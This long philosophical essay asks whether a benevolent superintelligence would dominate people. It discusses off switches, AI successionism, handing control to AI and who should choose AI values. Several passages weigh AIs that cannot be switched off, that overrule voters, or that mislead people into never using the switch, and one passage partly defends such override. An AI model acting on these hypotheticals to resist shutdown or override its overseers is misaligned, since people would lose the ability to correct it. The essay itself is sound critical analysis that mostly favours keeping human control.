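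Pettit replies that people who live under a master complain mainly about the master's power, and only secondarily about their own rank. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Kolodny thinks such power makes someone inferior only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker one submits to it. On this view, Nora would no longer be Torvald's inferior if he regretted his power and never used it, and she ignored it. Pettit thinks she would still have a complaint, because Torvald could change his mind and the law would back him. A superintelligence that regretted its power over people would be in Torvald's position.

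Pettit's argument is stronger when it comes to dignity as standing. Under an AI that treated everyone alike, people might remain equal to one another, but their judgement would count only as long as the AI let it. Two prisoners in identical cells are also equals, but neither can decide to leave. Kolodny's view does help explain why living under an AI might be less humiliating than living under a ruling class, since no one would have to defer to another person as a superior.

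### Is God a master too?

Luck suspects that Sparrow's argument proves too much. If "God" replaces "a friendly superintelligence" in the premises, the conclusion is that people should not want God to exist. Anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe he does, therefore has to reject one of the premises or find a relevant difference between God and a friendly AI.

Luck borrows a minimal idea of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne to avoid relying on any one religion. This God can do anything, knows everything and is perfectly free, and is therefore perfectly good, because someone who knows what is best and has no irrational impulses will do it. It doesn't matter whether God ever intervenes in the world, as long as God could.

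Luck then tests each of Sparrow's reasons for thinking that a friendly AI would dominate people:

- **Goodness.** God would interfere only for good reasons, but people would have no control over it. Pettit regards even well-meant interference as domination if it follows the interferer's idea of someone's interests in place of their own.
- **Consultation.** A good God might ask people's opinion before flooding the world, but they could not remove God from power if they disliked the decision.
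- **Built-in limits.** A perfectly good God can't want to do wrong, and philosophers don't usually conclude that God is not an agent. Most people can't genuinely want to torture a child for fun either. So an AI could probably be unable to want certain things and still be an agent.
- **The eyeball test.** Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal.

Luck finds no difference that would save Sparrow's argument. But some people would accept the conclusion about God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for instance, wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that.

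Luck also gives too little weight to some differences between God and a superintelligent AI. God is good by definition, whereas people would have to verify that an AI was good. People are also deciding whether to build superintelligence, but they can't decide whether God exists. A woman who hopes there is a God does nothing to her atheist neighbour, but if she helps to build an AI that nobody can overrule, she gives him a ruler he never asked for.

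In *Republicanism*, after setting out how a republic should restrain its officials, Pettit worried that these restraints might be unattainable, and that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain such a state. Luck takes this as a hint that Pettit's intuitions may differ from Sparrow's, but admits that it may be only a rhetorical flourish. Even taken literally, the remark is weak support for AI rule, because Pettit was wondering who could be trusted to run institutions that citizens control. An incorruptible machine might run them very well, but that is no reason to take control away from citizens.

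### Wanting less than complete freedom

Luck's main argument is against the premise that people should want to be free, at least if that means as free as possible. Luck imagines a friendly superintelligence that helps people invent technologies that make them rich, decadent and afraid of losing what they have. They decide to attack every alien civilisation that has superintelligence or might soon develop it. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and people end up destroying or dominating all other sentient life. In another, it can, and it stops them.

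The second future is clearly better, even though the AI in it dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something can still interfere for the right reasons.

Stopping a wrong would not always justify interfering. Luck thinks it would be a mistake to interfere every time a parent scolds a child slightly too harshly, because parents would lose too much freedom, but that it would be right to stop a parent burning a child with a cigarette. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children because children could not otherwise get the care and intimacy they need, but that this domination should be kept to a minimum.

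The comparison with parents shows that domination is sometimes acceptable, but not that adults should accept it, and Luck doesn't claim otherwise. One difference is that parents' power over their children ends when the children grow up.

The story about the aliens is more persuasive, but it supports a much narrower power than AI rule. People have no right to kill their neighbours, so an AI that stopped them would not take away anything they were entitled to. It could do that without deciding other policies, such as how much to spend on schools. But it would have to decide what counts as an atrocity. It might conclude that factory farming is one and close every chicken farm on Earth. It might be right, but nobody could reopen the farms if it were wrong.

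Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power. He claims only that if such an AI would be bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason, provided it left people as free as it rightly could.

### An off switch that nobody would use

Suppose a superintelligence runs a country's economy. The people can switch it off by majority vote, and the switch works, but there is no chance that they will ever vote to use it. Whether the AI dominates them depends on why they would never vote to switch it off.

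They may be satisfied with it. If they would vote to switch it off as soon as it started jailing its critics, they have standby control over the AI, like the rider with the loose reins. Simpson explains that Pettit thinks citizens keep a government in check in much the same way, through their readiness to vote it out, protest or, in the extreme case, revolt. Citizens who never revolt can still be free, as long as they would revolt if they had to. Sparrow's argument gives no reason to object to an AI like this.

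But people may also leave the AI on because they can't live without it. When Darrach asked why nobody could just unplug a computer that got out of hand, Minsky said that switching off a system that ran a country's economy would be "like cutting off its food supply". He added that if the United States switched its system off, it would be at the mercy of the Russians, who were only about three years behind. In a country that dependent, being able to switch the AI off wouldn't give people control over it, because they would vote to keep it even if it jailed its critics.

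The AI might also persuade people never to use the switch, which would be fine if it gave them accurate reasons. But if it misled them about what would happen without the AI, Pettit would count this as interference, and the vote would not protect them.

The off switch poses a problem for Luck's argument, because people who had decided to wipe out the aliens would switch the AI off first. The AI in Luck's better future therefore has to be one that they can't switch off. People would have to give up their override long before anyone planned an atrocity, and they would not get it back if the AI turned out to have bad judgement.

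### An AI that protects people from one another

Sparrow's argument is hardest to accept when humans dominate other humans. A husband might control his wife's money and threaten to hurt her if she leaves, while the police do nothing. A superintelligence could stop him within the hour and keep him from ever threatening her again, and it could do the same for everyone in her position.

If freedom means non-interference, the woman is much freer with the AI. *Freedom and Actual Interference* argues that a law can interfere with people and still protect them from greater interference, and the same would apply to an AI. In Pettit's theory, however, protection is not enough, because a state that protects its citizens from one another becomes a new master unless they control it. Likewise, the AI would free her from her husband but then have more power over her than he ever did.

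She might reasonably choose the AI anyway. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, and a kind power that never touches her may seem far better than a cruel one she lives with every day. But the AI's power is worse in that it covers her whole life and she can't divorce it. Sparrow can say she would be unfree in both cases, but that doesn't help her choose.

Simpson thinks nobody can ever be free in Pettit's sense. To be free of domination by their government, people need the power to resist it together. But a group with that power can also gang up on any one of its members. Simpson imagines a man from India's lowest caste taking water from a village well shared with higher castes. His neighbours have given up caste prejudice and wish him no harm, but only their convictions stop them from joining together to attack him. Pettit says a master dominates a slave even if the master means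 well, so by that standard the neighbours still dominate the man.

If Simpson is right, the premise that nobody is free while something dominates them implies that everyone is already unfree, so it would be odd to object to AI for taking away a freedom nobody had. Pettit replies by distinguishing a person or group that can interfere with you from one that merely might come to exist. Friendly villagers who have no plan to attack a man, and don't know that the others would join in, are not a group with power over him. Hostile racists in a café do have power as a group over a customer if each knows that the others would help him throw the customer out.

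This reply is plausible, but it strengthens the case against the AI. A superintelligence would already exist and know what it could do, without having to assemble a mob or find out who would support it.

However, the woman doesn't need an AI that nobody can overrule. An AI controlled by elected officials could enforce laws against domestic abuse and protect her just as quickly. But officials and voters could get it wrong. If most voters didn't care about abused wives, they could tell the AI to leave abusive husbands alone, and she would be better off with an AI that ignored the voters.

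### Does a master need a will?

This section has so far considered a superintelligence that could decide to interfere. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that much simpler systems already dominate people. For example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window in case adverts for rings appear on his partner's devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he changes his behaviour because of an advertising algorithm he can't control. Hamilton compares him to a slave flattering a master. Teenagers similarly change how they treat their friends to suit Snapchat's ranking of friendships.

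The ring example is not very convincing. A man who takes an umbrella because it might rain also changes his behaviour in response to something he can't control, but the weather isn't his master. The company that runs the adverts might be a master, since its managers could decide to change how the adverts work. Hamilton tends to treat the algorithm and the company as a single source of power, but the stronger examples concern people, such as Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg rejecting changes that might have limited the spread of inflammatory posts.

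Sparks and Jayaram argue that automated systems can't dominate anyone, because they have no will, and could even make people freer. A police officer with broad discretion can decide whether to search you, so you have a reason to be deferential to him. A system that applies a fixed rule has no moods, and how you speak to it doesn't change the result.

They accept that such a system can still carry out the will of whoever set it up, as when a bank designs an algorithm to serve its own interests. The system reduces domination only if citizens' representatives introduce it, people can contest its decisions, and it relies on factors that everyone can accept. Hamilton endorses these conditions and wants users to have more control over algorithms, backed by international institutions that can hold technology companies to account.

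Sparks and Jayaram say in a footnote that part of their argument would fail for a highly advanced AI with something like a will. A superintelligence might well be such an AI. In Pettit's account, an agent is a system that can reliably achieve a goal in changing circumstances, guided by its picture of the world. It doesn't have to be conscious. To dominate people, an agent also has to know that it has the power to interfere with them. A system that chooses adverts probably doesn't know this, but an AI would have to know it if it planned a national budget and could predict how people would respond.

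Not everyone thinks domination needs an agent. Dorothea Gädeke, whose work Sparks and Jayaram discuss, describes a mugger in a park who could overpower both men and women. In a sexist society that punishes only attacks on men, she argues, women are dominated and men are not, because the law gives women a lower standing. By that reasoning, a system could dominate people without wanting anything, if it marked some of them as inferior. Her account would apply to an AI that gave one group fewer rights, but not to one that treated everyone the same.

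A country might also depend on thousands of automated systems that have no goals of their own and that nobody can redirect. Pettit treats obstacles with no agent behind them as limits on what people can do, not as domination, so on his account the citizens would have no master. If particular people had set goals for the systems, those people would be the masters. But even without a master, citizens would have no say over matters such as their pensions, and they would lose standing because their judgement would no longer count. The dignity objection must therefore involve more than domination.

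Sparks and Jayaram point out that people can blame and resent a human official, who is likely to mind. This makes the relationship slightly more equal, because each side is vulnerable to the other. An automated system with no will lacks this vulnerability, so citizens could criticise it, but resenting it would be misplaced. A superintelligence with a will could be a proper target for blame, though it might not mind being blamed.

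### Whether to build it

Sparrow concludes that people who think AI research might lead to superintelligence should reconsider doing the research at all, and that making the AI friendly would be a distraction because a friendly AI would be just as powerful. In 2023, Sparrow found it hard to judge whether superintelligence was likely, but companies now trying to build it can hardly use that uncertainty as an excuse.

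The argument justifies refusing to build a superintelligence until its makers can show that people would keep a working override. If they can't show this, they should never build it, however kind they expect it to be. The argument doesn't justify stopping all AI research, since it gives no reason to object to systems that people can correct.

Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pet, though they should see this as a threat and not a promise. An example might be an engineered plague that only an AI with unlimited powers could contain. Someone who accepts this is treating domination as a very great harm that something else could outweigh, which is fairly close to Luck's view.

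If domination is one harm among others, the case for accepting it depends on how much of it a particular benefit requires. Most of the benefits people hope for require little. An AI could discover a cure for Alzheimer's disease while people kept the ability to switch it off, so the value of the cure is not a reason to give up that ability. The case for an AI that no one can overrule is strongest where human control is itself the danger, as with a government planning genocide, but even then the AI would keep its power after the danger had passed.

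Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert believed people would have to solve the problem of controlling computers before putting them in charge of anything essential to society's survival. Sparrow and Luck could both accept that order. In the meantime, people will die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. But waiting leaves a country free to change its mind, which it can't do after handing over control.

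## Is life without control worse if people are well cared for?

Sparrow objects to living as an AI's pet because the AI could interfere with people at will. Others would object even if it never interfered with anyone. They think a life can be safe, rich and free and still lack something if other minds have already dealt with everything important.

Imagining people who have everything except control helps to answer this question. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described such a society, the Culture, in a series of novels that began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). The Culture has no money because nobody is short of anything. Its citizens stay healthy for about four hundred years, look however they like and have glands that release pleasant drugs on command. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and habitats where they live.

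*The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes Banks's fictional society, the Culture, as liberalism on the largest possible scale. It also points out that Banks talks about how "nice" the Culture is but keeps writing about hidden cruelties and unfulfilled desires. His choice of subjects is weak evidence against living there, because novels need characters with problems.

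Banks names one desire that the Culture can't satisfy from within, "the urge not to feel useless". Its citizens justify their easy lives through the work of Contact, an organisation that studies less advanced civilisations and sometimes interferes in their history for their own good. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on aligning superintelligent AI, argues that Contact doesn't solve the problem, because a Mind could do the same work better and faster. If a Mind could end a war in an afternoon, sending a human diplomat mainly benefits the diplomat. Yudkowsky finds the same flaw in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch, though Aslan could have defeated her without them.

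The Culture's citizens may have lost several things at once that a baker in an ordinary town still has. She chose her trade and learned it through years of trial and error, so she has shaped her own life. She has a share in collective decisions, because she can vote out a council that wants to close her street. Her neighbours also need her, since they would have no bread without her work. People can have some of these things without the others. A retired widower may have a vote and be free to spend his day as he likes, even though nobody would notice if he did nothing.

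An experiment published in 1976 by the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suggests that good care isn't always enough. On one floor of a Connecticut nursing home, the manager told residents that they were responsible for their own rooms and time, and let them choose a plant to look after. On another floor, he told residents that the staff were responsible for making them happy, and nurses watered the plants. Three weeks later, the residents with more responsibility were happier, more active and more alert. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 residents in that group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor.

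The experiment was small, and the researchers later published a correction that made the difference in deaths look more like chance. It also can't show whether losing choices matters more than losing responsibility, because residents with their own plants had more choices and also had to keep the plants alive.

### Being needed

Yudkowsky ranks this loss first among the Culture's faults because he thinks people "need to be needed". He suggests keeping superintelligences out of human affairs, or giving any new human-level people different emotions. People alive today could also gradually grow into Minds. One reader replied that somebody would want to grow as fast as possible, leaving everyone else living next to a Mind again. Another proposed creating new people who care little about status, so that everybody already alive could impress someone. Kant would probably object that this treats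 the new people merely as an audience.

The philosopher Dan Williams expects people to stop needing one another even if no machine ever takes charge. In *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, he argues that the biggest effects of AI will come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well". A man might now borrow his neighbour's ladder when his roof leaks, and ring a friend when his marriage is in trouble. If AI handles both problems better, he will stop asking either of them for help. *Let Me Google that For You* similarly argues that people who never ask for favours think they are being selfless, but can deprive others of the chance to give.

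Leaving decisions to people wouldn't prevent this loss, because their own decisions would cause it. If each person picked the better helper, neighbours would stop lending each other ladders without anyone voting for that. A country could reserve some jobs for humans, but a nurse whose patients would recover faster with a machine would be in much the same position as the children in Narnia. Governments may also find it easier to ignore people whom nobody depends on, but that is a separate loss, of influence, and could harm even someone who enjoys being useless.

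Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) offers some comfort about life in a "solved world", in which technology can do every practical task better than people can. Bostrom thinks that traditions and relationships could still give people things to do that nobody can do for them. A robot could keep a grave tidy, but if the point is for a granddaughter to remember her grandfather, she has to go herself. A boy in a school play wants his own father in the audience, even if a stranger would pay closer attention.

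That leaves fewer ways to be needed than people have now, but it's unclear how much a person's dignity depends on being needed. Kant's distinction implies that usefulness belongs to a person's price, so a man whom nobody needs has the same worth as a heart surgeon. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He thinks that if people's lives in the Culture aren't good enough to justify themselves, people need to change them, and that good works can't make up the difference. The risk here is to people's self-respect, though some would mind losing it much less than others, and many exhausted parents would enjoy a year of being needed less.

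### Running one's own life

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, John Danaher distinguishes moral agents from moral patients. A moral agent can act on an understanding of right and wrong and take responsibility for the result. A moral patient is someone to whom others owe moral duties, and who can benefit or suffer, but who doesn't take charge of their own moral life. Adults are normally both, and babies are only patients. Danaher's argument is:

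1. Anything that suppresses people's moral agency threatens some of the foundational values of liberal societies.
2. Current trends in robotics and AI will probably suppress it.
3. So those trends threaten those values.

Danaher doesn't think AI will take away anyone's capacity for agency, but he compares that capacity to a muscle that wastes away without exercise. In the film *Wall-E*, for example, kindly robots carry people around on motorised chairs and feed them junk food, and the passengers have little reason to get up.

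The second premise is true only if agency declines nearly everywhere, because people who lose it in one area can use it in another. Someone who no longer has to drive can spend the journey planning a charity. Danaher therefore examines each of the main outlets for agency. AI may take people's jobs, and a basic income would replace their wages but make them recipients of a benefit. They might turn to politics, but officials will increasingly approve recommendations they can't assess. They would still have a private life, but apps already help people choose partners and push them to exercise.

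The step about private life is the weakest. Someone who uses a fitness app still has to do the running. Danaher also concedes that work makes many people miserable and can itself suppress agency. A woman with two jobs and a sick mother has very little control over her own life, and a society rich enough to support them both might give her much more control.

The temptation to let a machine do the work is real, though. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), the writer Jack Despain Zhou describes a friend who asked Claude to improve a tool-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a computer-perfect sequence of button presses that finishes the game as fast as possible. The friend had never speedrun the game, and he had a world record after a couple of days. He got the result that other people had worked for while doing very little of the work himself. Yudkowsky similarly complains that when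 citizens of the Culture want something, a Mind tells them how to get it instead of letting them work it out.

Bostrom thinks the problem goes well beyond jobs. If a pill kept people fit and AI chose clothes they liked better than their own choices, there would be less point in exercising or shopping. One of his solutions is to adopt goals that include one's own effort. For example, a golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club herself, and no machine can do that for her. Bostrom adds that pleasure, rich experience and activities worth doing for their own sake would still be valuable in a solved world.

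Yudkowsky objects that the Culture's games have no enduring consequences. That is true of an evening of cards, but someone who spends ten years learning the violin becomes a different person, and may play with the same three friends for the rest of her life. So an AI could avoid most of this loss by letting people do things themselves when they ask to. They would have to keep asking, knowing the AI could give them the finished result in seconds. Some wouldn't manage it, just as many people who want to write a novel watch television instead, but they would still have chosen that life.

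### A share in collective decisions

A citizen who misses challenges can take up the violin. She can't, on her own, gain a say in whether her country goes to war, because either citizens have that power together or none of them does. A mock parliament wouldn't replace it, because its debates don't change any laws.

Danaher describes an official who stops someone's welfare payments on the advice of an algorithm he can't question. An electorate would be in the official's position if it voted for whatever an AI proposed because nobody could judge the alternatives.

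If an AI took over, ordinary citizens would lose more than their individual influence. In a country with 50 million voters, one person's vote almost never changes the result, so a citizen who cared only about her own influence would hardly notice losing it. But voters can remove a government together, and each of them counts equally when they do. They would all lose that power at once, along with the standing it gives them.

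An AI could avoid this loss more fully than any other by leaving decisions to people. It could work out what each policy would do, explain the results and then carry out whatever the voters chose. Part of the point of a vote is that the decision comes from the citizens, and a machine can't supply that for them, any more than it can make their promises or get married on their behalf. Yudkowsky's objection to Contact therefore doesn't clearly apply here, even though the AI would be letting people do something it could do better. The citizens would make some worse decisions than the AI would, but they could reduce the harm by taking its advice.

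### Serving ants

All this assumes that people can understand the options. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that they could if AI became as far above people as people are above ants. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. The humans must do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts, rather than what humans think is best for them.

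Conitzer writes a series of memoirs by these humans, and something goes wrong in each. In one, humans do only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never study disease, so they don't know what to do when an epidemic kills the colonies. In another, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm them in vast numbers, release them beside the nests and try to spear them before they eat too many ants.

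Other humans understand disease but may only give the ants information, and they can't explain a fungus to an ant. Humans who may act only in ways that ants would recognise steer infected ants away from the nest. An antifungal would save the colonies, but these humans can't use it because ants couldn't understand it. In a later memoir, humans treat the anthill as sacred but may change everything else. To protect this one species, which doesn't know what a planet is, they fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy.

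The last memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about this, and they can't ask the ants.

Unlike these ants, people can want a cure without knowing how it works, and can tell whether they got better. An instruction to keep people healthy by any safe method, and to stop if they object, would allow the antifungal. So a far superior mind could probably serve most of the purposes people already have, such as curing diseases and growing food.

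It would have more trouble with possibilities that people have no concepts for. The AI could leave such a possibility alone, but then people might miss something wonderful and never know. It could try to teach them enough to judge it, which might be impossible with human brains as they are. Or it could decide for them, like the Council, and they would lose their say in what may be the most important decisions of all. Leaving some possibilities unused seems the best option, at least at first, because people could change their minds later if they came to understand more.

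The comparison with ants may exaggerate the gap, since ants don't have language or science. Conitzer accepts that many alignment researchers may have a less capable AI in mind, and that their methods could still be valuable for it. But if he is right about far more capable AI, people could keep every vote they have now and still have no real say in much of what was possible.

### Preferring to be looked after

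Some people would accept these losses in return for good enough care. Airline passengers let pilots fly the plane, and the parents of a dying child would gladly give up their votes for a cure. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" to mean the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Zhou quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's suggestion for what to tell an AI of godlike intelligence and benevolence: "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." That instruction makes sense only if the AI is that good, and people would have to establish this before giving the instruction.

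Zhou replies that nobody has a single will for an AI to carry out. A smoker wants a cigarette and also wants to give up, and a country contains far more conflicts. Any permanent settlement of these conflicts would leave permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. This is a strong objection to arranging the universe once and for all, but a weaker one to letting an AI run the hospitals for five years, after which the losers could try to persuade everyone else.

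Some people expect a handover of control to AI without wanting one. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who said that permanent human disempowerment under a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than everyone dying. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better solution. The only plan Mowshowitz considers better is not to build superintelligence. These views are about whether a handover can be avoided, so they aren't evidence that life without control would be good.

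The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold argue that a safe superintelligence would have to be morally better than human beings, who find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers. Its care might then extend to people's morals, and it might stop them from favouring their own group, so skilfully that they never noticed the restrictions. Price and Vold ask whether people want "a life in a well-curated moral zoo".

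They point out that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as when countries abolished slavery and banned child labor in factories. But people won those arguments with one another and changed their own laws, while the inhabitants of the zoo would behave better without having decided anything.

Price and Vold conclude that giving machines general intelligence means giving them moral authority too. They think this would be a radical end to human exceptionalism, the idea that human beings are in a class of their own, and a reason to be cautious about wanting such machines. However, a machine could have good moral judgement without having authority. An AI could tell a hospital that its waiting list discriminates against poor patients, and leave the hospital responsible for what it does next.

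### Giving way to better minds

A more radical view is that humanity should make way for AI. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Vox's definition of "AI successionists", who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand it the world even if people went extinct. Torres thinks the label hides a larger group who want to replace the human species with transformed versions of themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers.

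It's easy to attribute these views to people who may not hold them. In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system. Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to humans afterwards, but *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers thought he meant AI should replace them.

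Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Sutton has also called succession inevitable, but that is not a reason to welcome it, just as the certainty of death is not a reason to refuse medicine.

In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that many people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, and he thinks this group is more dangerous. Total utilitarians hold that the right act is whatever produces the greatest sum of pleasure minus suffering, no matter whose. If AI systems could get far more pleasure than people from the same electricity, the theory would seem to imply that the AI systems should get all of it. Hendrycks quotes the philosophers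 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who wrote that total well-being would eventually be much greater in a world populated by such "super-beneficiaries".

Shulman and Bostrom also describe a compromise in which AI systems get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium. It would be very comfortable, since 0.01% of the stars in the Milky Way is at least ten million stars. But it has the same problem as the Culture, because humans might have no say in what happened outside it.

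Hendrycks worries more that nobody could guarantee people would be well cared for. If voters decided to limit AI's power, utilitarian employees who thought this would deprive the universe of too much happiness might release an AI that could overrule the voters. Hendrycks has no evidence that anyone plans this, and allows that perhaps none of the people he names want humanity to go extinct. But he cites researcher Andrew Critch's guess that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. The guess is poor evidence for that figure, but even a small fraction could matter if it included people with access to the most capable models.

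*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers), praised the article and urged readers to have an answer ready. One good answer is that utilitarians have strong reasons to keep people in control. Nobody knows whether AI systems can feel pleasure, and a misaligned one would not aim for anyone's happiness, including that of other machines.

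Utilitarians can also say that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute a theory, since slave owners didn't like being told to count their slaves' happiness equally. Hendrycks prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, which gives more weight to the well-being of people one is more closely connected to. That explains why parents may put their own children first. But a slave owner could have said that he felt closer to his neighbours than to his slaves, so the theory has to explain why closeness doesn't excuse him.

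Even if AI systems turn out to matter as much as people, that wouldn't mean people should disappear to make room for them. Conitzer asks what people would do if a superintelligence discovered that the right thing was to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard. Someone who believes in objective moral facts can't rule this out in advance, but could reasonably demand an extraordinary amount of evidence before agreeing to something so final.

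In 2008, Yudkowsky wanted to leave this question open. He wanted the first superintelligence to have no feelings, if possible, because nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of sentient mind. He thought he should not decide on his own authority that humanity had given way to a successor, when six billion other people had a stake in the answer.

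## May the builders of AI choose for everyone else?

Yudkowsky didn't think he could settle humanity's future on his own authority. The companies trying to build superintelligence have the same problem on a larger scale, because nearly everyone on Earth would live with a result that almost nobody has agreed to. Some people fear this will split humanity into a few who decide and many who live with the decisions.

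### Wealth, power and standing

Suppose an AI company's systems replace most human workers. A former lorry driver now lives on a state benefit, while an early investor in the company owns three houses, so their wealth is unequal. The company's chief executive decides what the AI will refuse to do, and the driver has no influence over that, so their power to decide is unequal. If officials take the chief executive's objections seriously and ignore the driver's, the two also have unequal standing.

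These inequalities don't always go together. A lottery winner gets money but no extra say in government. A central bank governor has more power than many richer people, but has to answer to legislators. In England in 1890, a rich widow could own a factory but not vote in parliamentary elections, while many of the men who worked for her could.

The feared divide is mainly about the power to decide. It exists when a small group makes the most important decisions and nobody else can check or remove that group. Wealth makes the divide worse, because money buys lobbyists and computing power. The divide also leads to unequal standing, because the judgement of everyone outside the group stops counting. A generous income for the driver would not close it, because he would still have no say in those decisions.

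### Why pilots aren't a ruling class

Experts already have great power over other people. A pilot could kill 200 passengers, and a few engineers in a control room could black out a city, but nobody thinks of them as a ruling class. The pilot's power covers one flight, to a place the passengers chose. A regulator with its own experts can take away her licence. She needs other people to refuel the plane, grow her food and teach her children.

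AI builders already differ from her in some ways. The same model can tutor children, draft laws and screen job applicants, so whoever trains it affects all three at once. Their work is also harder for outsiders to check, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic illustrates.

But the builders still depend on chip factories, power stations, investors, customers and governments that could shut them down. If a company's AI could do all that work and also defend the company, its leaders would no longer need anyone's cooperation. They would be a ruling class, even if they were modest and gave most of their money away.

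### Power over nature and power over people

C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that what people call humanity's power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and contraception. A man who buys a plane ticket can fly only because other people agree to carry him, and others can use planes to bomb his house.

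Lewis's claim is too general. A child vaccinated against measles is safer from the disease for years, and nobody can use that protection to control her. The claim does fit technologies whose owners can later withdraw them or change the terms, such as an AI that runs on a company's own computers.

Lewis was most worried about education and eugenics. He imagined a generation of "Conditioners" who could give their descendants whatever conscience they liked. Later generations would be weaker because they would be the product of someone else's choices. The Conditioners would have only their own impulses to guide them, since they would regard morality as something they manufacture. The staff of AI companies aren't in that position, because they have ordinary moral beliefs and argue about them. But a company that chose the values of an AI that taught most of the world's children would have some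 of the Conditioners' power.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a related argument about genetic enhancement in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). A daughter whose parents make her practise the piano can argue with them and later give it up, but if they choose her genes for musical talent, she can't argue with that choice or undo it. He thought such genetic choices would create a lasting asymmetry between designer and designed that is foreign to a society of equals.

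AI builders design machines, not people, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. A girl with an AI tutor can reject what it taught her, much as she can give up the piano. The argument applies better to people born after a handover of control, who would inherit an arrangement that someone else designed and they could not change. Citizens are also born under laws they didn't choose, but they can usually amend them.

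*Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), by Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy, quotes a passage about an elite that controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work, so "the masses will be superfluous". In the passage, a ruthless elite might kill them, while a kind one might keep them healthy and occupied with hobbies, but with the status of domestic animals. Joy found the passage in a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and was disturbed to learn that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with homemade bombs. Joy condemned the murders but thought the reasoning deserved an answer.

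The passage doesn't show that an elite would want to do any of this. Rich countries already support many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners. But pensioners can vote, and their children work and pay taxes. Joy asks what would protect people who had no way to influence a government.

Hibbard thinks existing political arrangements depend on people having roughly similar minds. The highest human IQ is about twice the average, whereas the largest computers are thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. If intelligence varied as much as computing power does, people with the best machines would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Hibbard therefore calls for the public to debate, in advance, a new social contract under which intelligent machines serve everyone and not only their owners.

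Thomas Hobbes also based his social contract on rough equality. In *Leviathan* (1651), he observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others, so everyone has a reason to make peace. The builders of a superintelligence might have no such reason. If Hibbard's contract relies on bargaining, people have to agree to it while the builders still need them.

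### A shopping assistant that won't buy meat

Builders already choose values for other people to live with. After a model has learned from a huge amount of text, its developer trains it further to give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer or that follow written principles. Someone at the company has to decide whether the model will help a woman in pain find out about assisted dying, or help a teenager write a pamphlet against the monarchy. Hundreds of millions of people then use an assistant that follows those decisions.

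In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether the builders of AI wrong its users by choosing its values for them. They separate the technical problem of making an AI follow certain values from the problem of deciding what those values should be. Training on people's ratings solves only the technical problem, even though it can look democratic, because the company must still choose whose ratings to use. It could hire philosophers or ask the public.

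To show that the public should decide because anything else would be illegitimate coercion, they think one would have to establish four claims:

1. People who set an AI's values can coerce its users.
2. That coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. Leaving the choice to experts could not prevent or justify it.

Suppose a man's AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of its values. Steingrüber and Baum think that this does not coerce him if he can use another assistant or walk to a butcher, just as a vegan supermarket does not coerce its customers. But if every shop took orders only through that assistant, the company behind it would have coerced him. Whether the refusal is coercion or product design therefore depends largely on whether he can buy meat another way.

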